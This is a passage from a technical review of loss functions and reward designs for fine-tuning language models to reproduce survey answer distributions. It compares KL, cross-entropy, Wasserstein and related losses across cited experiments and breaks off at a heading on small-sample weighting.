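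Results on other ordered tasks give this argument some support. On the photographs of faces, three of four networks put more people in exactly the right age group when trained with Hou and colleagues' squared loss than with cross-entropy, by about two to four percentage points. The fourth did 1.7 points worse. Lin added the squared cumulative loss to cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.3, for questions that ask a language model to pick a level on a rubric. The average error was 0.232 levels, against 0.311 for an existing recipe based on cross-entropy alone, while overall accuracy was about the same (84.6% against 85.2%). But the test had only 64 rubric questions, and Lin also changed the optimiser and added three other terms, so the squared loss may explain only part of the improvement.

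The usual argument for these losses assumes hard labels, so it is weaker for surveys, where the targets are soft labels. Hou and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both argue for the losses by comparing two predictions that give the right answer the same probability, where one puts the rest on nearby options and the other puts it on distant ones. With a hard label, cross-entropy scores the two predictions the same because it uses only the probability of the right answer. A soft label gives every option its own target, so cross-entropy already trains the model on where the rest of the probability belongs. A language model can also read the words "Agree" and "Strongly agree" in the prompt, and Kasa and colleagues point out that such models pick up the order of labels from their meaning.

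An order-aware loss can do worse than cross-entropy even when the evaluation measure takes order into account. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trained models to predict numbers digit by digit and evaluated them with the continuous form of the ranked probability score. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the best result, 0.2165, compared with 0.2197 for training on the score itself and 0.2219 for threshold cross-entropy. The gap is small, and the score-trained models were at a disadvantage because they checked only 2 of 9,999 possible thresholds for each example. A five-point question has only four thresholds, so a model can compute all of them exactly. Still, the result shows that training directly on the evaluation measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it. On survey data, Cao and colleagues found that Wasserstein loss did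 worse than KL, though they judged both by a measure that ignores order.

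## What experiments comparing the losses found

Two studies have compared these losses on survey distributions, and their results seem to conflict. Suh and colleagues found that training with KL or Wasserstein loss gave about the same Wasserstein distance. Cao and colleagues found that KL performed much better than every other loss they tried, including cross-entropy, which should have performed the same as KL. Comparisons on ratings of text and on images of manuscripts help explain the difference. No one appears to have published a comparison on survey data that includes the squared cumulative loss, although the theoretical case for it is the strongest of the order-aware losses.

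### A tie on Pew questions

Suh and colleagues trained the base model Llama-2-7B on 90% of OpinionQA and kept the other 10% for validation. They used forward KL in one run and plain Wasserstein loss in another, and tracked both measures throughout. Wasserstein distance, the measure they cared about most, settled at a similar level on the validation data in both runs, but KL ended higher after Wasserstein training.

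The result appears as curves, without final figures or repeated runs. A tenth of OpinionQA is only about 50 questions, so a modest difference between the losses could have gone unnoticed.

Two predictions can have the same Wasserstein distance from the target but different KL values. In the running example, suppose one model moves 0.10 of the probability from "Agree" to "Neither". Another moves almost all the probability on "Strongly disagree" to "Disagree", leaving only 0.0001. Both have a Wasserstein distance of about 0.10 from the target, but their KL values are 0.034 and 0.61. Suh and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that KL penalises very low probabilities, and that correcting those hardly changes the overall shape of the distribution.

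The reverse can't happen to the same degree. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the total probability in the wrong place is at most √(KL/2). None of it has to move more than n − 1 steps, so

W(p, q) ≤ (n − 1) √(KL(p||q)/2)

A low KL therefore guarantees a low Wasserstein distance, but KL can be arbitrarily large even when the Wasserstein distance is low. If models trained with the two losses do reach the same Wasserstein distance, that is a reason to train with KL.

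### A clear win on the World Values Survey

Cao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with each of four losses. The score is again 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. The table also includes three reference points from their main experiment. "Familiar" questions appeared in training with other countries' answers. The figures for new questions are averages over three test sets.

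| Model | African countries, familiar questions | New questions | Average of all five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with KL | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.823 |
| Trained with cross-entropy | 0.809 | 0.758 | 0.778 |
| Trained with Jensen-Shannon | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.771 |
| Trained with Wasserstein | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.756 |
| Trained with KL, wrong country in the prompt | 0.826 | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| Instruct model, untrained | 0.650 | 0.586 | 0.613 |
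| Base model, untrained | 0.768 | 0.759 | 0.765 |

Fine-tuning with any of the four losses improved the Instruct model, and the three alternatives to KL achieved between 68% and 79% of its average gain. However, the KL model did better on average with the wrong country in its prompt than the other three models did with the right one. On new questions, the alternatives brought the Instruct model only to about the level its base version reached without survey training, so they may have taught it little more than to be less certain.

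The gaps are also larger on familiar questions. Cross-entropy trails KL by 0.078 on the two familiar sets and by 0.023 on the three new ones, and the other two losses follow the same pattern. The models trained with these three losses look undertrained rather than overfitted, because an overfitted model would do relatively well on the questions it trained on.

### The cross-entropy result

Cross-entropy and KL have identical gradients when they use the same soft target, so the difference between their formulas can't have caused the gap. Cao and colleagues don't define their cross-entropy loss, and the gap remains unexplained, though it has several possible causes.

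The cross-entropy run may have used hard labels, but in the Pew experiments, training on the most common answer gave only 15% to a third of the benefit of soft labels, compared with 79% here. This comparison is rough, because an overconfident Instruct model can gain a lot just by becoming less certain. If the hard labels were single sampled answers, the gradients would have been noisier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that this noise did no harm on images, although they trained for 200 epochs, which gave it more chance to average out.

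The cross-entropy run may also have taken probabilities over the whole vocabulary, as the usual language-model loss does, while the KL run used only the option tokens. Some of the training would then have gone toward raising the total probability of the option tokens, which the score ignores. A difference in scaling is a less likely explanation. By default, the training library PyTorch divides KL by the number of options as well as the number of examples, but divides cross-entropy only by the number of examples. AdamW would cancel most of a constant factor like this.

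The remaining possible explanation is chance. If the cross-entropy run used soft labels over the option tokens, it was a second run of the KL training. Two runs of the same method would then differ by 0.045 on average, and KL's leads over Jensen-Shannon (0.052) and Wasserstein (0.067) would be barely larger than the noise. If the run used something else, the result doesn't show how well cross-entropy against survey shares works. Either way, the result is no reason to choose KL over soft-label cross-entropy.

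Soft-label cross-entropy and KL divergence should give similar results, as they did in an image study. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) trained a ResNet50 network to recognise styles of handwriting, with targets based on experts' profiles, and tested the two losses as separate variants. On small patches of the manuscripts, Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.351 with hard labels and between 0.294 and 0.300 with soft ones. Switching to soft labels thus lowered it by at least 0.051, while results for the soft-label losses differed by at most 0.006.

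### Ratings from a handful of annotators

Researchers who study disagreement among annotators face a similar problem, since they often have a few people's ratings of each text on a numbered scale. Their loss comparisons include more repeated runs than the survey studies do, but use smaller models and much noisier targets.

Ignatev and colleagues entered the DeMeVa system in LeWiDi-2025, a competition on learning from disagreement. They compared Wasserstein loss with cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, on two rating tasks with ordered scales. In the first, at least four annotators rated the sarcasm of each item on a six-point scale. In the second, which had only 400 training pairs, four annotators rated whether two sentences were paraphrases on an eleven-point scale. The table gives the average Wasserstein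 distance on the test data, in scale points, and its standard deviation over three seeds.

| Loss | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative Jensen-Shannon | 0.831 ± 0.01 | 1.677 ± 0.10 |
| Cumulative Jensen-Shannon, averaged with MAE | 0.813 ± 0.00 | 1.694 ± 0.03 |
| Wasserstein | 0.800 ± 0.01 | 1.590 ± 0.12 |
| Wasserstein, averaged with MAE | 0.797 ± 0.01 | 1.558 ± 0.10 |

Ignatev and colleagues suspected that, with the plain formulas, a model could blur its predictions by spreading small errors over neighbouring ratings without much penalty, as long as the cumulative distribution stayed close to the target. They therefore averaged each model's predictions with those of a model trained on mean absolute error (MAE), hoping to bring the peak of the distribution closer to the right place. The rows with MAE show these averaged predictions. The averaging made little difference, and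 combining two models' predictions this way often helps slightly in any case.

They also seem to worry about the opposite of what happens. When each target comes from a few people, Wasserstein loss makes predictions too narrow, as the previous section showed.

Wasserstein loss performed better on sarcasm by about three standard deviations, but on paraphrases the gap was smaller than the variation between seeds. Neither result shows whether Wasserstein loss beats cross-entropy, because the comparison did not include plain cross-entropy. The closest model in the same paper combined soft-label cross-entropy with a second task of predicting which cluster an item belonged to. It scored 1.66 on paraphrases, a difference that was also smaller than the variation between seeds. GPT-4o scored 1.12 without fine-tuning when shown examples of each annotator's earlier ratings and explanations, so on this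 small dataset the choice of loss mattered much less than the choice of method.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, included KL and used larger datasets. They turned each text into a vector with a pretrained sentence encoder, trained the same network on these vectors with each of four losses, and repeated this on five random splits of the data. "Threshold cross-entropy" is the sum over yes-or-no questions described in the previous section. Another loss adds the squared error in the predicted mean to Wasserstein distance. The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted variance of each text's ratings, so lower is better.

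| Loss | Offensiveness, 3 points | Hate speech, 3 points | Toxicity, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.227 | 0.216 | 1.179 |
| Wasserstein plus error in the mean | 0.206 | 0.197 | 1.087 |
| Threshold cross-entropy | 0.248 | 0.204 | 1.056 |
| KL | 0.251 | 0.206 | 1.061 |

Wasserstein loss did better than KL on offensiveness and worse on toxicity, each time by roughly two standard deviations. The ranking of the two losses thus reversed between datasets even though the network was the same. Zhang and Çöltekin write that adding the error in the mean to the loss consistently beat KL, but it did not beat KL on toxicity.

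The ranking of the losses also depends on the measure. On toxicity, Wasserstein loss had the highest squared error of the four, but it was narrowly the best at ordering texts from least to most disputed (a correlation of 0.307, against 0.298 for KL). Both results are possible because a model can order texts correctly and still get the size of the disagreement wrong.

Both losses have a bias that could produce this reversal. With few annotators, Wasserstein loss tends to understate the variance, and the error can be larger on a five-point scale because there is more variance. KL loss tends to overstate the variance when the network can't tell two texts apart, because a mixture of their ratings varies more than the ratings of a typical text. Either bias could do more harm, depending on the data. Zhang and Çöltekin didn't test this explanation.

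### Why the results disagree

The two survey studies probably disagree mainly because they started from different kinds of model. Suh and colleagues started from a base model that was about as far from the human answers as a uniform guess. Cao and colleagues started from an Instruct model that did much worse than its base version. When a model is almost certain of one answer, the gradients of Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein loss nearly vanish, while the gradient of KL stays large. This fits the signs of undertraining in Cao and colleagues' results and, except for cross-entropy, the order of the losses. But they compared the losses on only one model, so this explanation is untested.

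Jo got over half of fine-tuning's improvement by adjusting a single temperature, so a loss that reduces overconfidence faster can look much better than other losses without teaching the model more about people's opinions.

The learning rate could have added to the gap. Cao and colleagues list a single rate, 0.0001, and don't mention tuning it for each loss. Suh and colleagues searched over three learning rates and three batch sizes for their main models, but don't describe a separate search for the Wasserstein run. AdamW corrects for constant differences in scale between losses, but not for differences in how their gradients change during training. Wasserstein loss needs smaller steps near the target, while Jensen-Shannon needs larger ones at the start if the model is overconfident, so one learning rate is unlikely to suit both.

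The choice of measure can also determine which loss performs best. In the running example, moving 0.10 from "Agree" to "Strongly agree" gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.013 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.10. Moving it to "Disagree" instead gives 0.009 and 0.20, so the second prediction is better by Jensen-Shannon divergence but worse by Wasserstein distance. Measures also differ on real surveys. Skobelev and colleagues examined about 34,000 question-group pairs after fine-tuning and compared each pair's KL with the error in its concentration, the chance that two random respondents give the same answer. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.26 to 0.46 across twelve combinations of model and survey.

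*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* warns that a divergence similar to the training loss is not a neutral measure, and Ignatev and colleagues say it is unsurprising that Wasserstein loss did best when scored by Wasserstein distance. However, Jensen-Shannon loss came third of four in Cao and colleagues' comparison, even though the score was Jensen-Shannon divergence. It should have come close to the top if it had trained properly.

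With few annotators, models trained with Wasserstein loss have an advantage beyond being scored with the same formula. Suppose four people drawn from the population in the running example rate an item, and the score is the Wasserstein distance to their four answers. A model that predicts the true distribution has an expected distance of 0.65. One that predicts (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0) has a lower expected distance, 0.56, although it gives both extremes no probability and has about half the true variance. Training with Wasserstein loss on such small samples leads to this kind of prediction, so the bias that the loss creates improves the score. Ignatev and colleagues saw a symptom of this in the competition, where models that gave smoother distributions generally scored poorly. The objection applies less to the tie that Suh and colleagues found, because most of their groups are large.

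### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would train the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model with each of six losses: forward KL, soft-label cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein, the squared cumulative loss, and a mixture of the squared loss with cross-entropy. Forward KL and soft-label cross-entropy have the same gradients, so any difference between their results would come from noise between runs or a mistake in the code.

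A further set of runs would test the effect of overconfidence directly. Researchers would first train the instruction-tuned model briefly with cross-entropy, until its predictions were about as spread out as people's answers, and then switch to each of the six losses. If Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein loss matched KL from this starting point and from the base model, but not from the original instruction-tuned model, their weak gradients early in training would explain the gap. If they still did worse than KL on every measure, the gap would have another cause.

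Each loss would need its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials and a learning rate that falls towards zero during training. Researchers could choose the settings twice, once by validation KL and once by validation Wasserstein distance, to see whether the ranking changed. They would score every model on every measure, including the errors in the predicted mean, variance and share of respondents who agree. They should report the scores both before and after fitting a single temperature on the validation questions, to separate what a model has learned about opinions from how confident it is.

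The test questions should be new to the model, and each group should have several hundred respondents so that narrow predictions don't get an unfair advantage in the scores. Order-aware losses should be compared with the others only on questions with ordered answers. Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole questions, because the answers of 22 groups to the same question are not 22 independent tests.

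The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 17 runs per loss. For a difference twice that size, they need about six. Comparing six losses from three starting points, with six runs of each combination, would take 108 runs, plus the searches for learning rates. Cao and colleagues trained on a single A100 GPU, so a university laboratory could run the experiment.

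## Distribution training when the answer is generated text

The losses described so far compare two short lists: the share of people who chose each option and the model's probability for each option token. When the model writes its answer in words, no single token stands for an option. Someone who agrees that public transport should be free could write "Agree", "I agree" or "Yes, it should be", so the model's probability of agreement is a total over texts:

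q(a) = Σ P(y), summed over every text y that expresses answer a

Each P(y) is a product of token probabilities, and there are far too many texts to sum over. The problem is worst for models that reason before they answer, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, as Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) point out in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*. Numbered options can also take more than one token. If a tokeniser splits "10" in two, the token "1" could be the answer 1 or the start of 10. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) left answers 10 and 11 out of one method's training data in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* because those answers took several tokens.

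Training on option letters may also leave the model's written opinions unchanged. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on OpinionQA option letters, then asked it eight open questions, such as what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each. Its answers did not differ discernibly from the original model's.

### Splitting the target into a tree

If researchers can list the possible answers, they can turn the target distribution into a target for every token. The target for a next token v, after the text s written so far, is

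target(v | s) = (share of answers that begin with s and then v) / (share of answers that begin with s)

The running example makes a small tree when the options are written as words. The table assumes that each word is one token.

| Text so far | Next token | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Strongly" | 0.20 |
| Nothing | "Disagree" | 0.20 |
| Nothing | "Neither" | 0.25 |
| Nothing | "Agree" | 0.35 |
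| "Strongly" | "disagree" | 0.50 |
| "Strongly" | "agree" | 0.50 |
| Any complete answer | End of text | 1.00 |

The model then trains with forward KL at each branching point. Weighting each point by p(s), the share of answers that pass through it, gives exactly the KL between the distributions of whole answers:

KL over answers = Σₛ p(s) · KL(target(·|s) || model(·|s))

Suppose the model matches the target distribution for the first token exactly but follows "Strongly" with "agree" 90% of the time. A loss on the first token alone would be zero, although the model gives "Strongly disagree" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.10. The KL after "Strongly" is 0.51, and a fifth of answers begin with that token, so the tree loss is 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 0.10.

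Other positive weights don't move the minimum, but they change which errors the loss penalizes most during training. Jo gives the first token a weight of 5, 10 or 20 and every later branching point a weight of 1, because an early mistake affects everything after it. A weight of 5 happens to match the KL formula in this example.

With the tree, the model also learns only one wording per answer, because alternatives such as "I agree" have a target probability of zero. This is harmless when the options are fixed, but it limits the method for open questions.

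### Training on sampled completions

The tree is unnecessary if the model trains on whole answers sampled from the target distribution, using ordinary next-token cross-entropy. The expected loss has the same minimum as the soft-label loss, for the same reason as with single tokens. This method needs no list of possible answers, and answers people wrote in their own words are already samples.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean. The models were trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. Tree training took 189 updates per model. Training on samples took 1,988, because each sample shows only one path through the tree,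 so the model had to see each prompt many times with new draws.

Both methods reduced the Wasserstein error, scaled by the target's width, by a median factor of two to four. With the same number of updates, their results were statistically indistinguishable. The tenfold difference therefore seems to reflect the setting Baldelli and colleagues chose rather than a measured minimum for sampling.

The training also made models' answers more varied on requests such as naming a random city. For Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% with tree training and to 36% with samples, although the share fell for three small models. Scores on arithmetic word problems dropped substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short, direct answers discouraged the models from reasoning at length.

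Most of these tests give the distribution in the prompt, so they measure whether a model can sample from it. A survey model also has to predict the distribution of the group's answers.

Some researchers worry that cross-entropy on example texts overfits and narrows a model's output. *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* proposes minimising reverse KL with an entropy bonus, and reports more diverse output and better results in mathematics and coding. For surveys, that bonus would bias the predictions. With an entropy weight of γ, the best prediction is proportional to p^(1/(1+γ)), which is flatter than the target distribution p whenever people's answers are uneven.

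### Open questions from a game show

Jo tested tree training on questions with no fixed options, using a dataset based on the game show *Family Feud*. Each of its 8,714 questions comes with the answers of about 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10% of the questions, tested it on 80%, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings.

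Jo measured the model's distribution by generating 100 short answers per question, grouping those with similar meanings and matching the groups to the human answers. Jo then compared the model and human distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and equals 1 when they have no answer in common.

| Measure | Before training | After, test questions | After, training questions |
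|---|---|---|---|
| Average total variation distance | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Questions with no answer matching a human one | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Training helped, but the predictions were still far from the human answers. The evaluation may account for part of the gap. It allowed only the six most likely tokens at each step, which cuts off rare answers, and its results depend on how similar two answers must be to count as the same. Training also ignored synonyms, so if people had said "umbrella", it lowered the probability of "parasol", even though that was a reasonable answer.

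Jo also calculated the total probability of the exact wordings in the dataset. It was close to zero before training and clearly higher afterwards, though still far from one.

The side effects were larger than after training on letters. The model had learned to end its text after a few words, and it cut off about a third of the short stories it wrote. It also wrote more often about a girl in a village. Its jokes were more varied but consistently stopped before the punchline, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" However, its accuracy on MMLU rose, whereas training on OpinionQA letters had lowered it. Jo guesses that *Family Feud* answers contain more general knowledge than opinion polls do.

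### Choosing the answer before writing it

Another remedy is to reduce the problem to one token again. The model first produces a steering token that stands for an answer, then writes text to match. Training has to give the steering tokens the right probabilities and make the text match the chosen token.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) in *No Preference Left Behind*. Their model writes a "belief" token with a short description, such as "Very bad", and then a response that expresses that belief. A KL loss fits the token probabilities to the survey shares, and ordinary cross-entropy teaches the description. The preference loss DPO then trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that fits the chosen belief. People with opposite opinions no longer give contradictory examples, because each pair applies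 to only one belief.

The test of GDPO used GlobalOpinionQA questions for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, with responses written by GPT-3.5. Averaged over the three countries, Pythia-2.8B's Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey was 0.079 with GDPO, 0.128 with ordinary training on sampled texts and 0.355 with plain DPO.

These distances describe the belief tokens, but the responses often did not express the belief stated in the token. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% did. Errors of this kind distort the shares of small minorities most. If the text contradicts a correctly calibrated yes-or-no token 10% of the time, an answer with a 4% share appears in about 13% of texts (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1).

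*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 39 occupations, to make the gender, race or sentiment in repeated outputs match labour statistics or an even split. It also fit the steering tokens with KL, but replaced DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which scores desirable and undesirable texts separately instead of in pairs. The table gives the average absolute error in each category's share, over six targets, when the model only had to state the attribute.

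| Model | Untrained | Sampled completions | DPO | Steering token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.131 | 0.324 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.142 | 0.307 | 0.103 |

In ablations on Qwen2.5-7B, the KL loss accounted for most of the reduction in error. Removing it raised the average error to 0.26, while removing KTO raised it only to 0.12.

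Longer texts were much harder to control. In stories about someone's working day, training left Qwen2.5-7B's error for an even gender split in US occupations unchanged at 0.38. Its error for sentiment fell from 0.42 to 0.32, and the smaller Qwen model's fell from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. Anyone who uses steering tokens for open-ended survey answers therefore needs to check the opinions in the finished text.

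### Why preference pairs favour the majority

The poor results for plain DPO have a mathematical explanation. Both teams drew the preferred answers from the target distribution and the rejected ones at random from the other options. Answer i then beats answer j in proportion to pᵢ and loses to it in proportion to pⱼ. If ref is the model before DPO and β controls how closely training keeps to it, the loss is lowest when

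β [ln(qᵢ/refᵢ) − ln(qⱼ/refⱼ)] = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), so qᵢ ∝ refᵢ · pᵢ^(1/β)

With the common setting β = 0.1, DPO raises each share to the tenth power. A model that already matched the running example perfectly would end up with 0.97 on "Agree". Yao and colleagues saw this kind of drift in training, where the model's preference for majority responses grew while its preference for minority responses stayed negative and became more so.

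This formula can't explain one failure that Jiang and colleagues report. On every even gender split, DPO had an error of exactly 0.500, which means the model always chose the same gender. The formula predicts no change from the starting model when both shares are equal, so something else in the data or the training must have caused that collapse.

### Rewards for single answers

Reinforcement learning works without a tree or example texts. The model writes answers, a program identifies the option each one expresses, and training makes texts with higher rewards more likely, so what the model learns depends on how the reward is defined.

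An obvious choice is to give 1 when the answer matches a real respondent's and 0 otherwise. If the prompt describes only the group, the expected reward is Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ. Raising it is the same as lowering 1 minus the probability of each person's answer, the loss shown earlier to push all the probability onto one option. The gradient in the logits is

∂/∂zₖ Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ = qₖ (pₖ − Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ)

Even a perfect model moves away from the target. At q = p, the gradient is +0.037 for "Agree" and −0.015 for each extreme.

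Researchers usually subtract β · KL(q||ref) from the reward to keep the model close to the starting model. The prediction that maximizes this penalized reward is qₖ ∝ refₖ · exp(pₖ/β), which *Logics-STEM* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt of the starting model. Even if the starting model already matches the survey distribution exactly, training with β = 0.04 still gives "Agree" a probability of 0.93.

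Rewarding every valid answer equally would avoid this, because answers with the same reward keep their relative shares, as *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows. But equal rewards can't correct shares that were wrong before training.

### Rewards for matching a distribution

Each answer needs its own reward when a model is trained to match a target distribution with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This popular algorithm generates a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer is given the same score, based on how far the group's distribution is from the target, the subtraction reduces all the rewards to zero, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say*.

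*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from any divergence D. The gradient of D is Σₖ (∂D/∂qₖ)∇qₖ, and each ∇qₖ is the average of ∇ ln P(y) over all generated texts, with texts that don't express option k counted as zero. Giving each text the reward −∂D/∂qₖ, where k is the option it expresses, therefore lowers D on average without requiring a sum over all possible wordings. Ma and colleagues use the same kind of reward for ordered options, based on cumulative shares. The table applies these formulas to the overconfident prediction (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10), with m again the average of p and q.

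| Divergence | Reward for option k | "Agree" | "Strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | pₖ − qₖ | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Forward KL | pₖ/qₖ − 1 | −0.30 | +1.00 |
| Reverse KL | ln(pₖ/qₖ) | −0.36 | +0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ ln(mₖ/qₖ) | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| Half the squared cumulative loss | Σ of F_p(j) − F_q(j) over j ≥ k | 0.00 | +0.30 |

In practice q is unknown, so Kulkarni and colleagues estimate it from the 16 or 32 answers in a group. An option that is missing from the group gets no reward. For the nearly certain model from the discussion of KL, which puts 0.001 on every option except "Agree", the exact forward KL gradient would push up the logit of "Strongly disagree" by 0.099. But that answer never appears in 98% of groups of 16. When it appears once, its estimated share is 1/16 instead of 0.001, so its reward is 0.6 instead of 99. The average push falls to about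 0.001, and forward KL loses its main advantage for overconfident models. For this reason, Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned their mathematics and programming models on examples from every category.

Small groups also bias any reward that contains a logarithm. Let q̂ be an option's share among K generated answers. Expanding the logarithm around q gives

ln q̂ ≈ ln q + (q̂ − q)/q − (q̂ − q)²/(2q²)

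Since q̂ equals q on average and has variance q(1 − q)/K,

E[ln q̂] ≈ ln q − (1 − q)/(2Kq)

Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) derive this error in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* and warn that it is largest for rare answers. With 16 generated answers, the error is 0.06 for an option with probability 0.35 and 0.28 for an option with probability 0.10.

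The reverse KL reward subtracts ln q̂, so this error alone would favour rare answers. But the model only gets a reward for an answer it has just generated, and counting that answer towards its own share raises the estimate by about (1 − q)/K, which more than cancels the first error. If the model in the running example already matched p, every reward should be zero. With groups of 16, the average reward would instead be −0.33 for each extreme answer and −0.06 for "Agree", so training would make the distribution too narrow.

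For squared error, Arabi and colleagues remove this bias by leaving each answer out of its own count. Subtracting the group average reintroduces a little of it, but with groups of 64 the best prediction shifts by at most 0.016 in total variation distance. No exact correction exists for the logarithm. Mohri and colleagues prove that even the best possible estimator has some error, which shrinks as the inverse square of the group size.

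### Do distribution rewards work?

Squared error is unbiased, but that doesn't make it the best choice. Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems in a fixed mixture of human or programming languages. Reverse KL came closest to the mixture in five of six tests, and squared error was furthest from it in four. Forward KL did best on a simpler task where every listed option was valid. All their prompts shared one target distribution, but a survey model needs a different one for each question and group.

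Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on draws from urns and on opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with the target shares stated in the prompt. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond sampling noise on test prompts. When the prompts omitted these shares, so that the model had to infer opinions from the country, the reduction was still 56% to 69% across the two tasks.

Training with rewards may also harm a model's other abilities less than supervised training does. In Arabi and colleagues' experiments on mathematical distributions, cross-entropy lowered the MMLU score from 58.4% to 48.2%, while the squared-error reward left it at 58.3%. Cross-entropy fit the training distributions better, but the reward did slightly better on new families of distributions.

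Ma and colleagues come closest to simulating a survey. They gave Qwen3-4B a respondent's profile with up to 12 attributes, had it reason before answering, and combined an exact-match reward with a distribution reward. They kept a running average of the model's answers for each group and question because respondents from the same group rarely appeared together in a batch. The table shows results on new Pew questions. "Group correlation" measures whether each group's answers differ from the overall answers in the same direction as they do among real people.

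| Method | Exact matches | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| Exact-match reward | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.310 |
| Exact-match and distribution rewards | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.328 |
| Forward KL on the answer token | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| True overall shares for everyone | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Adding the distribution reward lowered the divergence by 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. The exact-match reward alone didn't make the distributions worse than the untrained model's, probably because different profiles still led to different answers.

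KL training had a much lower divergence than either reward but barely distinguished between groups. This can happen because most groups differ little from the population as a whole, so giving every group the same overall shares (bottom row) produces the lowest divergence of all.

Ma and colleagues' KL training setup probably weakened the differences between groups in the model's predictions. Each prompt contained the respondent's full profile, but the target was the answer distribution of one randomly chosen group that the respondent belonged to. For a married Republican from the South, the target might be the distribution for Republicans, southerners, married people or everyone. The prompt didn't specify which group had been chosen, so forward KL trained the model toward the average of these distributions, in which party gets no more weight than marital status. Suh and colleagues avoided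 this by naming only one group in each prompt, and a fair comparison of KL with distribution rewards would use prompts of that kind.

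## Targets estimated from few respondents

In the running example, pollsters ask only n people rather than everyone in the group, so the model trains on observed shares p̂ that differ by chance from the true shares p. The difference hardly matters for groups with many respondents. But survey datasets include groups with a few dozen respondents or fewer, and a target estimated from 15 people is typically further from p than a uniform distribution is.

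### How far a sample strays

Let dᵢ = p̂ᵢ − pᵢ be the error in the share for option i. When the errors are small, the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 gives

KL(p̂||p) ≈ Σᵢ dᵢ + Σᵢ dᵢ²/(2pᵢ)

The errors dᵢ sum to zero because both sets of shares sum to one. The average of dᵢ² is the variance of a sample share, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so with K options

E[KL(p̂||p)] ≈ Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)/(2n) = (K − 1)/(2n)

For five options this is 0.02 nats with 100 respondents and 0.13 with 15. The true shares cancel out, so when n is large the result is the same for a divided group and a nearly unanimous one. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proves that the average approaches this value as n grows, and cites an upper limit of ln(1 + (K − 1)/n) that holds for any n and equals 0.24 with 15 respondents. The exact average for the running example is 0.15, while a uniform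 guess is only 0.12 from the truth, measured in the same direction.

The error in individual targets varies a lot around the average. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, show that with n respondents and K options, 2n times the KL divergence between the target and the true distribution approaches a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom as n grows. With 100 respondents and five options, about one target in 20 has a divergence above 0.047, which is close to that of the overconfident prediction used throughout (0.058).

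Small samples also make people look more alike than they are. Two random members of the group in the running example give the same answer 24.5% of the time, but estimating this rate by summing the squared answer shares from a sample of 15 gives 29.5% on average. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this bias by measuring agreement only between different respondents. Training a model to reproduce the observed shares does not correct for it.

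### How weights shrink the sample

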